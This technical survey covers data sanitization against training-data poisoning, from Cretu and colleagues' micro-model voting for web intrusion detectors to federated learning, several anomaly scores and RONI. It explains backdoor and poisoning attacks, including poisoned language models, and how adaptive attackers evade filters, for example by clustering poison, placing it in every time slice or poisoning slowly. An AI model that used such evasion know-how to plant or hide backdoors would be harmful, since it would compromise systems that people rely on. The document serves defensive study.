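# Data sanitization with anomaly detectors as a defence against poisoning, from Cretu et al. (2008) to federated learning

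## What data sanitization is and which attacks it is meant to stop

Data sanitization is a defence for machine-learning systems that learn from data their operators do not fully control. Before training the final model, the operator runs an anomaly detector over the training set: a rule or model that gives each item a score for how unlike the rest it is. The operator then removes the items that score highest and trains on what remains. (The same term can mean erasing private data from files or disks, which is not the sense here.)

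Cretu and colleagues developed the method in 2007 and 2008 for software that monitors network traffic for intrusions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits them with the first such procedure for unlabelled data. The method has since become a standard defence against attacks on training data in general, for systems from spam filters to image classifiers. It is harder to apply in federated learning, where the training data stay on many separate devices and nobody can inspect them in one place.

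### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Attackers have tried poisoning on deployed systems, mostly ones that keep learning from their users. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with the public on Twitter. According to NIST, at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam filter.

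Some attackers want to degrade the model's overall performance. NIST classes this as an availability attack, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), calls it indiscriminate poisoning. For example, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Each attack message contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, and training on them raises the spam score of every ordinary word they contain.

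A few attack messages can sharply raise the score of a word that is rare in the training mail. Suppose an inbox has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score in SpamBayes, where 1 means that only spam contains it, is 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary messages means the word occurs in 103 spam messages, which raises its score to 0.83. In the experiment, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 genuine ones, a poison rate of 1% by number of messages, was enough to make the filter useless to most users. The attack was conspicuous by volume, however, since 204 attack messages contained about seven times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

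Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only on inputs the attacker chooses. The pattern that activates it is called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that recognises US traffic signs. They copied training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, relabelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs and added the copies to the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

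Cinà and colleagues list targeted poisoning as a further category: the attacker causes errors on a few particular inputs, with no trigger at all.

Routine testing reveals a model that has become worse at everything. A backdoored model passes because the operator's test images do not contain the trigger, so catching the poison before training matters more for backdoors. This defence requires the operator to train the model, however. In the scenario Gu and colleagues considered, a customer pays an outside firm to train the network, and the firm is the attacker. Filtering the data first would not help that customer, because the firm can add its poison afterwards.

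### The procedure in four steps

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes data sanitization in notation that covers most versions of it. Each training point is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. The training set $D = D_c \cup D_p$ combines the clean points $D_c$ with the poisoned points $D_p$, where $|D_p| = \epsilon |D_c|$. The defender has only $D$ and does not know which points are poisoned.

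1. Fit the detector. The defender computes the detector's parameters $\beta = B(D)$ from all the data, clean and poisoned. The function $B$ is specific to the kind of detector.
2. Score every point. The score function $s_\beta(x, y)$ returns a number for how anomalous the point is.
3. Drop the points at or above the threshold. The threshold $\tau_y$ can differ from class to class. Points with $s_\beta(x, y) < \tau_y$ make up the feasible set $F_\beta$, and the defender keeps $D_{san} = D \cap F_\beta$.
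4. Train on the rest. The defender looks for the model parameters $\hat{\theta}$ with the lowest training loss on $D_{san}$.

One of the simplest detectors measures how far a point lies from its class centroid, the average of all inputs with the same label. Here $\beta$ consists of the centroids of all classes, and the score is the straight-line distance $s_\beta(x, y) = \lVert x - \beta_y \rVert_2$. A handwritten "7" that looks like no other "7" in the set gets a high score. Other detectors use a different $B$ and $s_\beta$ but keep steps 3 and 4.

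The defender has to choose a threshold, usually without knowing what score a poisoned point will get. Koh and colleagues therefore assume a rule that discards a fixed share of each class, such as the most anomalous 5%. This rule removes points even from a training set that nobody has attacked.

### Why poison should be visible, and how that can fail

Data sanitization assumes that poisoned points differ from the rest of the training data. Cinà and colleagues give the strongest version of this premise, that poisoned points must differ because otherwise they would have no effect on training. Koh and colleagues reach the same idea from the attacker's side. Data that resemble the clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker has to place the poison elsewhere, and a defender can block this by discarding points that look too different.

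The argument is incomplete. Effective poison differs from clean data in some way, but not necessarily in the way the detector measures, such as distance from a centroid. Dictionary emails are enormous, so almost any detector that considers length would flag them, but other harmful points look normal.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) press this objection furthest in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is correct, so a filter that discarded such pictures would also have to discard many legitimate rare ones. Their next example involves no tampering with the training data. Adding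 a tennis ball to an image pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", because that is how the class looks in the original data. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) describe a related backdoor that makes a model classify all green cars as birds. The car's colour is the trigger, so the attacker adds no mark to the picture.

From such cases Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. This still allows for filters that work well when their assumptions hold. Many existing defences assume, for example, that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's internal representation of them. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set, meaning the one for which a single additional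 training example changes the model's output most. If some natural feature is stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one. It is therefore useful to ask what any sanitization method assumes and whether an attacker could easily make that assumption false.

The procedure's first step is another weak point. The defender fits the detector to $D$, including the poison, so the attacker can influence what counts as normal. How much this matters depends on the detector. If poisoned points make up 3% of a class, they move its centroid 3% of the way from the average clean point towards the average poisoned one, which is usually too little to hide them. A detector that scores each point by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour is much easier to evade. Six poisoned points in a tight group all get low scores,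 however far the group lies from the other data, because each has five close neighbours within the group. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it, can exploit both weaknesses.

### Federated learning and a second way in

Federated learning is a way of training a model in which clients keep their data and send model updates to a server, which combines them. The clients may be phones or whole organisations such as hospitals; Google uses the method for its Gboard phone keyboard. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, a round begins when the server chooses a set of available clients, typically 50 to 5,000 when they are phones. Each chosen client downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and computes the client update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, in the basic version by averaging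 them. It may do so under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only their sum. The server then applies the combined update to the shared model and begins the next round. A typical phone application needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

In this arrangement no single party holds $D$, so no one can carry out the first of the four steps. Avent and colleagues observed in 2019 that sanitization does not work directly in federated settings, because it generally needs the clients' data or similar data. They left open whether it could be adapted without loss of privacy. The clients' data are also usually non-IID, meaning that different clients' data come from different distributions. One person's messages can therefore look strange next to everyone else's even when no attacker is involved.

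The attacker also gains a new option, model update poisoning, which means sending the server a falsified update, whatever the client's data. Data poisoning remains possible, in which someone relabels or alters the examples on a client and the client's software then trains on them as prescribed. Model update poisoning is more powerful because the attacker can choose the numbers in the update directly and ignore the prescribed training. Since poisoned data also produce a poisoned update, Avent and colleagues infer that any defence able to withstand arbitrary false updates will also withstand data poisoning. A defence against data poisoning may not stop false updates, however, because a filter that cleans the examples on a client has no effect on an attacker who never uses them.

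### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It was 90.3% for the yellow square on stop signs. This rate should be compared with a clean model's, because a trigger can confuse a network that has never seen it. In another attack by Gu and colleagues, the square was meant to make the network misread a sign as any other kind. The clean network misclassified 18% of the images with the square, and the backdoored network misclassified 98.7%.

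Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. An indiscriminate attacker tries to lower it. For backdoor attacks, it shows how well the attack stays hidden and, once a filter is in place, how much useful data the filter has removed. Overall accuracy can hide a larger drop in one class. In the stop-sign attack, it fell by only 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses similar measures for text models, recording each attack's success rate, the model's performance on its intended task before and after poisoning, and the share of data poisoned.

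The filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of poisoned items it lets through. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) warns that both rates may be fairly high when a detector has no labelled examples of poison to learn from.

A threshold that discards a fixed share of the training set sets a minimum false positive rate whenever that share is larger than the share of poisoned points. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 clean and 300 poisoned points, and the defender discards the 5% with the highest anomaly scores, which is 515 points. A perfect detector would catch all 300 poisoned points and still remove 215 clean ones, for a false positive rate of 2.15%. A detector no better than chance would also remove 515 points, but only about 15 would be poisoned.

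The balance gets worse as the poison rate falls, and that rate can be very low. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. A filter that discarded 5% of that data would remove almost entirely harmless text, even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents.

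## The original procedure of Cretu and colleagues

A signature-based intrusion detection system compares network traffic with patterns from known attacks, so it misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. By 2007, attackers also had tools that rewrote an attack's code for every copy they sent, so that no fixed pattern would match. An anomaly detector instead builds a model of the traffic a site normally receives and raises an alert for anything that departs too far from it, which can include new kinds of attack.

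Real traffic to a public web server contains attacks, and a detector trained on it learns them as normal. For example, Anagram, a detector developed at Columbia University, stores every n-gram in the content of its training packets. An n-gram is one of the overlapping strings of n bytes in a packet (five bytes in some of the experiments below). Anagram scores a new packet by the percentage of its n-grams that are missing from the store. If the training traffic contained one copy of an attack, the store holds all of that attack's n-grams and the next copy scores zero. Lowering the alert threshold does not help, because harmless packets with a little new content would set off alerts before the attack did.

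An operator could train on artificial traffic instead, but it may look nothing like the traffic the site receives. Labelling millions of real packets by hand is impractical. In the short workshop paper *Data Sanitization* (2007), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed using the detector to clean its own training data. *Casting out Demons* (2008) gives the full account. In their procedure, many small anomaly detectors filter the traffic, and one full-sized detector using the same algorithm trains on what is left and then monitors the site.

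### Micro-models and the vote

The procedure assumes that, in traffic recorded over several weeks, any particular attack appears in only a few short periods. A worm, for example, spreads quickly, then fades from the traffic as administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. Cretu and colleagues conceded exceptions, such as a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server, or the period when an aggressive worm is still spreading. They thought that unusually high or low entropy in the data might reveal such periods, but left this for later work.

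If the assumption holds, a detector trained on only a few hours of traffic will probably not have had a given attack in its training data. The procedure trains many such detectors and combines their votes.

1. Cut the traffic into slices. The training set $T$ becomes $\{md_1, md_2, \ldots, md_N\}$, where each slice $md_i$ covers $g$ hours. In the main experiments $g$ was three.
2. Train a micro-model on each slice. If $AD$ stands for the detector's training algorithm, then $M_i = AD(md_i)$.
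3. Test every packet against every micro-model. The label $L_{j,i}$ is 0 if micro-model $M_i$ accepts packet $P_j$ as normal and 1 if it flags the packet as abnormal.
4. Combine the labels into one score per packet, where $w_i$ is the weight of micro-model $M_i$ and $W$ is the sum of all the weights:

$$SCORE(P_j) = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \cdot L_{j,i}$$

5. Split the packets at a voting threshold $V$. Those with a score of at most $V$ form the sanitized set $T_{san}$, and the rest form $T_{abn}$. Training the detector on each gives a sanitized model $M_{san}$, which goes into operation, and an abnormal model $M_{abn}$, which describes what the vote threw out.

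The micro-models' votes can be weighted equally or by the number of packets in each model's slice. Cretu and colleagues found that weighting by packet count did slightly better. They also took the packets to be voted on from later traffic than the slices. This represents an operator who cannot store weeks of raw traffic and keeps only the much smaller micro-models.

$V$ determines how persistent an attack the vote can withstand. If a share $p$ of equally weighted micro-models has learned an attack as normal and the rest flag it, the attack's packets score $1 - p$, and the vote removes them only if $1 - p > V$. Cretu and colleagues write this condition as $1 - V > N_p$, where $N_p$ is the largest share of micro-models that the operator expects any one attack to poison.

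With 100 equally weighted micro-models and $V = 0.35$, an attack present in 4 slices gets 96 votes against it, scores 0.96 and is removed from the training data. An attack present in 70 slices scores 0.30 and stays. The minimum for staying is 65 slices, which gives a score of exactly 0.35.

A lower $V$ would stop more persistent attacks but also discard more harmless data. With $V = 0.35$, a legitimate request is kept only if at least 65 of the 100 micro-models classify it as normal. A request that only half of them accept scores 0.50 and is removed along with the attacks. Some of this loss is deliberate, because Cretu and colleagues wanted to discard irregular content such as the random strings in web cookies, which contain no information about a site's normal traffic. Yet they noted in the 2007 paper that removing rare but legitimate events may make the finished detector raise more false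 alerts.

The vote also limits how far an attacker can shift what counts as normal, whereas any detector fitted to all the data at once is vulnerable to such shifts. Ten thousand copies of an attack within one slice still corrupt only one micro-model in 100. Weighting by packet count loosens this limit, since the extra packets give that slice's micro-model more weight. Some later defences with mathematical guarantees also divide the training data into parts, train a model on each, and take a vote among the models.

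### The test on three web servers

Cretu and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers belonging to Columbia's computer science department. Gabriela Cretu, who by then published under the name Ciocarlie, describes the servers in more detail in her doctoral thesis, *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010). The server www carried the department's home page and directories, www1 led to the students' home pages, and lists hosted the mailing lists.

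Cretu and colleagues trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours of traffic, using three hours for each. They used the micro-models' votes to filter the next 100 hours and trained the sanitized model on the packets that passed. They tested it on the last 100 hours, then repeated the experiment with those two 100-hour stretches swapped. The test traffic contained 99 attack packets among about 775,000 on www1, 70 among 656,000 on www, and 81 among 26,000 on lists.

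Cretu and colleagues used two detectors, Anagram and Payl, both developed at Columbia. Unlike Anagram, Payl records how often each byte value normally occurs in packets of each length, and it flags a packet whose byte frequencies are too far from the average for its length. The false positive rates below are for the finished detector in operation and do not include harmless packets that the vote removed from the training data.

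| Detector and training | www1: detected | www1: false positives | www: detected | www: false positives | lists: detected | lists: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, unsanitized | 0% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Anagram with known signatures | 20.20% | 0.04% | 17.14% | 0.29% | 18.51% | 0.05% |
| Anagram, sanitized | 100% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.34% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Payl, unsanitized | 0% | 0.84% | 40% | 6.02% | 64.19% | 64.14% |
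| Payl, sanitized | 76.76% | 6.64% | 61% | 10.43% | 86.54% | 2.40% |

Without sanitization, Anagram missed every attack on every server because it had already stored the attacks' n-grams. For the second row, Cretu and colleagues gave it attack signatures from Snort, an intrusion detection system, and it detected about a fifth of the attacks. With sanitization, it detected all of them without signatures. Averaged over both detectors and all three servers, the detection rate rose from 17% to 87%, in line with the fivefold improvement that Cretu and colleagues claim in the 2008 paper.

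Payl gained less from sanitization because some of the attacks had byte frequencies close to those of normal traffic, so it could not reliably distinguish them even with cleaner training data. On lists, its false positive rate fell from 64.14% to 2.40% after sanitization, which Cretu and colleagues traced to packets of length 161. The unsanitized model had a bad average for that length, which set off many false alerts. The vote happened to classify the training packets of that length as abnormal, so the sanitized model had no average for them and used the one for length 178 instead. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how sanitization would affect false positives elsewhere.

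A false positive rate of 0.10% sounds negligible, but attack packets were rarer still. The 2007 paper gives the counts for www1, where the sanitized Anagram raised 99 true alerts and 776 false ones. About one alert in nine was real. The balance depends heavily on how much harmless traffic a server gets. At the rates in the table, the quiet lists server would have had about 26 false alerts to 81 true ones, whereas www would have had over 2,200 to 70. Payl's rate on www1 implies about 51,000 false alerts for 76 true ones. (The 2007 paper lists 70,392, which does not fit its own percentage.)

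Cretu and colleagues did not expect a person to read all of these. They proposed sending each suspicious packet to a shadow server, a copy of the real one with heavy instrumentation that can tell whether the packet does any harm. A false alert then delays a harmless request without blocking it. If normal processing takes time $l$, the shadow server is slower by a factor $O_s$ and the detector's false positive rate is $fp$, the average time becomes

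$$l' = l \cdot (1 - fp) + l \cdot O_s \cdot fp$$

The slower of the two instrumentation systems that Cretu and colleagues considered takes 44 times as long as the normal server. Average processing time on www1 would rise by 4.3% with the sanitized Anagram and nearly quadruple with the sanitized Payl. These estimates use the formula and the published overheads of the two instrumentation systems. They assume that the shadow server recognises every attack, although Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that such servers detect only certain classes of attack.

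Anagram's perfect detection rate needs qualification. All the attack packets in the recorded traffic came from four attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums, and the same four occurred on all three servers. Cretu and colleagues also injected four worms, among them CodeRed and CodeRed II, and both detectors recognised every instance after sanitized training. Even with the worms, the collection of attacks is small. The researchers also state that nobody could establish the full truth about so much real traffic, so an attack that neither they nor the detector noticed would be missing from their figures.

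Choosing $V$ is a more practical problem. Cretu and colleagues reported averages for the values of $V$ that performed best, which lay between 0.15 and 0.45. They could find those values because they knew which test packets were attacks. An operator with unlabelled traffic does not know this, and has no direct way to find $N_p$ either. Slice length raises a similar difficulty. A short slice confines an attack to fewer micro-models, but a slice that is too short contains too little normal traffic to train a reliable micro-model. Three-hour slices worked best in these experiments, again judged against known attacks.

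### An attack in every slice

An attack may evade a vote over time slices if it appears in all of them. Cretu and colleagues tested this by putting one packet of the phpBB attack mirela into every micro-model's slice and into the traffic for the sanitized model. With Anagram, weighted voting and $V = 0.35$, the detection rate fell from 100% to 29.29% on www1, 38.27% on www and 35.80% on lists. It did not fall to zero, presumably because the other three attacks share only part of their content with mirela.

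The attack needed very little poison. If the training hours on www1 were as busy as the test hours, its 100 slices held about 2.3 million packets, and the attacker controlled 100 of those packets. That is a poison rate of roughly 0.004%, compared with 1% in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. How evenly the poison is spread over time matters far more here than the total amount. False positive rates stayed the same or dropped slightly, so an operator watching the number of false alerts would have seen nothing wrong.

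Varying the attack did not help the attacker. Cretu and colleagues generated 2,100 versions of malicious code with CLET, a tool that disguises each copy differently. They put 20 versions into each of the 100 slices and the remaining 100 into the traffic for the sanitized model. Every micro-model flagged all 100, and on average 82% of the n-grams in them were new to the micro-models. The variation that helps the code evade signatures also prevents earlier versions from making later ones look normal. To poison this detector, the attacker has to keep sending content that repeats, which makes it easier for a signature to catch.

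Ciocarlie's thesis suggests, but does not test, two countermeasures that a single site could take. An attacker who does not know the slice length has to send the attack packet very often, so the operator could pick training packets at random and run them through the shadow server. If one turned out to be an attack, the operator would rebuild the micro-models without anything similar. Against an attacker who knows the settings and sends only as many attack packets as needed, the operator could instead pick packets to check from those the detector is least sure about.

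### Exchanging abnormal models between sites

The remedy that Cretu and colleagues did test uses abnormal models from other sites. An attack that fills one site's traffic may be brief at another, where the local vote removes it and it goes into that site's abnormal model. If the sites exchange abnormal models, the poisoned site can use them to clean its normal model. The sites do not exchange normal models, because normal traffic differs from site to site. The 2007 paper had mentioned such sharing as future work, and the 2008 paper calls it cross-sanitization.

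The site can use the models it receives in two ways. Direct differencing deletes from the local sanitized model every feature that also occurs in somebody else's abnormal model:

$$M_{cross} = M_{san} - \bigcup_i \left( M_{abn_i} \cap M_{san} \right)$$

Anagram's features are n-grams, so this amounts to removing items from a set. It does not work for a detector like Payl, whose model consists of statistics. Indirect differencing instead tests each packet that the site's own model accepts against all the abnormal models from other sites, discards the packet if it resembles any of them, and trains a new model on the rest.

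In the experiment, Cretu and colleagues poisoned one server's model at a time with each of the four attacks and assumed the other two servers were clean. The results below are averages over the four attacks.

| Server | Poisoned model: detected / false positives | Direct: detected / false positives | Direct: time | Indirect: detected / false positives | Indirect: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 44.94% / 0.10% | 100% / 0.24% | 14 s | 100% / 0.10% | 1,967 s |
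| www | 51.78% / 0.27% | 100% / 0.71% | 26 s | 100% / 0.26% | 1,732 s |
| lists | 47.53% / 0.25% | 100% / 0.48% | 17 s | 100% / 0.10% | 686 s |

Both methods restored full detection. Direct differencing took less than half a minute but roughly doubled the false positive rate or worse, while indirect differencing took between 11 and 33 minutes and caused no increase. (Ciocarlie's thesis revises some of these rates. The largest change is for direct differencing on lists, where it gives 0.16% instead of 0.48%, up from 0.10% before.)

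The difference comes from how much each method removed from the model. The poisoned model on www1 held 1,160,235 n-grams. Indirect differencing reduced this by 231, and direct differencing by 64,777. Most of what direct differencing deleted was therefore content that is ordinary on www1 but unusual on another server, rather than part of the attack. Deleting it caused legitimate requests with that content to set off alerts.

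The remedy requires that another site has seen the attack and filtered it successfully, a condition the experiment meets. Cretu and colleagues argue that poisoning every participant at once would take great resources and knowledge of who the participants are. But an attacker can target a single site. The attack then never enters any other site's abnormal model, so no other site can share a model of it. The experiment did not test this case, because all three servers had received all four attacks in their normal traffic.

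This was sanitization across sites, years before federated learning made the problem familiar. Each site kept its traffic to itself, shared a model instead, and used the other sites' models to clean its own data. As with federated filters, a participant could lie. A dishonest site could fill its abnormal model with content that was normal for its victim, which would then delete that content and be swamped by false alerts. Direct differencing had already caused milder damage of this kind with honest participants. Cretu and colleagues recognised the danger but left defences against it out of scope, suggesting that later systems might use reputation scores or methods that tolerate some dishonest members. The thesis explicitly assumes that the collaborating sites trust each other fully.

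### Automatic calibration and updating

Someone still had to choose the procedure's slice length and threshold, and a model trained once would go out of date as the site changed. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues set out to automate both choices and keep the model current, using only unlabelled traffic.

For the slice length, they measured how quickly new content stops appearing. They divided the traffic into windows of ten minutes and computed for each window

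$$L_i = \frac{r_i}{N_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the number of n-grams that appear for the first time in window $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of distinct n-grams so far. The ratio falls as the slice grows. When it has levelled off, the micro-model has seen a fair sample of normal traffic, and the slice ends there. Their test for this fits a straight line through the last ten values and checks that its slope is below 0.01 in size and that the ratio's standard deviation is below 0.1. The average slice came to about 2 hours and 22 minutes on www1 and 2 hours and 20 minutes on lists, not far from the three hours they had found by trial and error.

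For the threshold, they looked at how many packets the vote accepts as $V$ increases. Let $P(V)$ be that number. Packets that every micro-model accepts pass at any threshold, so only the disputed ones matter, and the share of these that pass is

$$p(V) = \frac{P(V) - P(0)}{P(1) - P(0)}$$

The method picks the $V$ at which $p(V) - V$ is largest, in order to accept as many of the disputed packets as possible at as low a threshold as possible. If most micro-models accept one clear group of packets and flag another, the difference has a sharp peak between the two. A low peak is a sign that the vote cannot separate the two groups, perhaps because the slices are the wrong length or the detector does not suit the data. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since the system can report the failure to the operator.

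The method set $V$ to 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. The vote would therefore withstand an attack present in just under 65% of the micro-models on www1 and just under 98% on lists, according to the condition $1 - V > N_p$. This protection is incidental, because the choice of $V$ is based on a gap in the scores and does not account for how persistent an attacker might be.

With both settings chosen automatically, Anagram detected 92.92% of attack packets on www1 with 0.16% false positives, compared with 100% and 0.10% for the settings chosen by hand. On lists, the automatic and manual results were identical. Losing seven percentage points on one server seems acceptable for a procedure that an operator could run without labelled attacks. The automatic results are also a fairer estimate of what the original method achieves, because nobody used labelled attacks to choose the settings. The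 evidence is narrower than before, though, as it covers only two servers, with the same four attacks.

To keep the model current, Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues used the latest 25 micro-models, which cover about 75 hours, and replaced the oldest with each new one. The micro-models then vote on the packets in their own slices, and the system trains a new sanitized model on the packets that pass. For www1, a complete update took a little over six minutes on a four-core computer, so it could easily finish before the next slice was ready.

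Over the original 500 hours, updating made little difference because the traffic hardly changed. On www1, detection rose from 94.68% to 98.37% and false positives from 0.61% to 0.62%. On lists, detection was 100% with or without updating, and false positives doubled from 0.13% to 0.26%. These rates include media files, which look random in Anagram's analysis and in a few slices raised the share of packets triggering alerts to as much as 30%. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues recommend sending such files to a specialised detector.

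The benefit of updating appeared in traffic recorded months later on www1. Alerts jumped for both the fixed and the updated model, but the updated model then adapted and its alert rate dropped below 1%, while the fixed model's stayed at about 7%. Cretu and colleagues did not report how many attacks either model caught in the later traffic, so the result shows that updating keeps the alert rate low, but not whether the updated model still detected attacks as well.

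Updating also makes slow poisoning easier. Suppose that $V$ stays at 0.35 and all micro-models have equal weight. With a fixed set of 100 micro-models, an attack has to be present in 65 three-hour slices, or more than eight days of traffic. With a moving set of 25, it needs only 17 slices, or a little over two days. Requiring more slices would slow the attack, but legitimate changes to the site have to pass the same test, so they would set off alerts for longer. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues say that their method cannot tell a legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. The attacker does have to know or guess the settings.

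Telling the two apart requires information from outside the traffic, such as abnormal models from other sites or the server's own responses, since a web server often answers a malformed request with an error page. In the thesis, Ciocarlie took the requests that had led to error pages out of the training data and used them to train the abnormal model. In a test on about 85 hours of traffic to www1, this cut false alerts from 181 to 120. The method does not protect against a successful attack, which may well produce a normal-looking response.

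Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues (2011) reported a larger trial in *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*. They ran Anagram with the sanitization procedure, automatic calibration and the exchange of abnormal models. The procedure was by then known as STAND, after the title of a 2007 report by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues. The data were eleven weeks of live traffic to web servers at Columbia and George Mason University, with two servers for the first eight weeks and three for the rest. They examined only the packets that contained text submitted by users, about 4 million out of more than 180 million.

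The trial supports the decision to share only abnormal models, because what was normal differed from site to site. Boggs and colleagues stored each normal model as a string of bits. Models from different universities had on average 3% of their set bits in common, compared with over 40% for models from the same server at different times.

Boggs and colleagues reduced false positives to 0.03% of the requests they examined and found at least three attacks that fitted no known class. Sanitization explains only part of this result, because they also changed the alert rule so that abnormal content at one site raised an alert only if it matched abnormal content at another. This rule screens out rare but harmless requests, which seldom occur at two sites, but an attack on a single site would raise no alert.

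## Choosing a detector and a threshold when the data can be inspected

Voting over time slices suits network traffic, which arrives in order over weeks. Labelled photographs or emails often have no useful time order, so the defender must recognise poison by some other property. A defender who holds the whole data set can compare each point with all the others, train models with and without it, or examine how a trained network represents it.

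### Five scores computed from the data

Koh and colleagues tried five detectors, chosen to cover a wide range of approaches. The formulas below are for tasks with two classes, labelled $1$ and $-1$.

The distance to the class centroid, $s_\beta(x, y) = \lVert x - \beta_y \rVert_2$, weights every feature equally. It works if clean points lie near their class centroid and poisoned points lie far from it. But with many features, small deviations in clean points add up to a large distance, so a poisoned point can deviate greatly in one feature without being farther from the centroid than clean points are. Suppose images have 784 pixels that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean image is then about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ units from the centroid. A poisoned image that differs from the centroid in only one pixel, by 25 standard deviations, is only 25 units away.

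The slab score counts only the direction that separates the two classes, on the assumption that poison has to move along it to do damage:

$$s_\beta(x, y) = \left| (x - \beta_y) \cdot (\beta_1 - \beta_{-1}) \right|$$

This score misses poison that deviates at right angles to the line between the centroids. For example, if the first class has its centroid at (0, 0) and the second at (4, 0), a point labelled as the first class scores 4 at (1, 10) and 8 at (2, 0). The defender would remove the point at (2, 0) first, even though the point at (1, 10) is five times as far from the first class's centroid.

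To use training loss as the score, the defender trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and removes the points with the highest loss. The score is $s_\beta(x, y) = \ell_\beta(x, y)$, the loss on one point under a model with parameters $\beta$. This method can expose an isolated mislabelled example, such as a single cat photograph labelled "dog", but it misses poison that the model fits. Training tends to fit a group of similar poisoned points because one adjustment lowers the loss on all of them. A successful backdoor is an extreme case because a network that has learned the trigger gives the poisoned images the labels the attacker chose, so their loss is low.

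Subspace distance relies on correlations between features. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, for example, so a few directions account for most of the variation in a set of images. The columns of $\beta$ are the top $k$ of these directions, the right singular vectors of the data matrix. The score is the length of what remains of $x$ after subtracting its components along them:

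$$s_\beta(x, y) = \lVert (I - \beta\beta^\top)x \rVert_2$$

Koh and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ that left at most 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained. Poison inside the subspace spanned by the $k$ directions scores close to zero, and a tight group of poisoned points can pull one of those directions towards itself.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $x$ to the $k$-th closest point in $D$, with $k = 5$ in these experiments. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class, so it can handle a class made up of several separate clumps, such as sevens written with and without a crossbar. If $k$ were raised to 50, an attacker would have to place 51 poisoned points close together, instead of six, to evade the detector, but the detector would also flag any isolated group of up to 50 genuine points.

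Koh and colleagues report that tightly clustered poisoned points tend to evade the loss, subspace and nearest-neighbour detectors, but not the two based on centroids. Combining a centroid-based detector with one of the others should therefore catch more attacks than combining two that fail in the same way, although Koh and colleagues also built attacks that evade all five.

### Testing a point by its effect on accuracy

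None of these scores measures harm. A strange point may do no damage, and a damaging one may look ordinary. Nelson and colleagues, who devised the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, proposed a filter called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) that measures damage directly. To test an email $Q$, they drew a training set $T_i$ of 20 messages and a validation set $V_i$ of 50 from the available mail, and did this five times. If $e(T, V)$ is the number of errors on $V$ after training on $T$, the average impact of the email is

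$$I(Q) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[ e(T_i \cup \{Q\}, V_i) - e(T_i, V_i) \right]$$

The defender discards emails whose impact is too high. In a preliminary experiment with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, RONI flagged every attack email and no ordinary spam. Adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between the two figures would have separated attack emails from ordinary spam.

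The effect is visible because the training sets are small; one message among 10,000 would rarely change any classification. The training sets also have to be clean, because adding an attack email has less effect on a sample that already contains one. If 1% of the mail is poisoned, about 18% of random 20-message samples contain at least one attack email.

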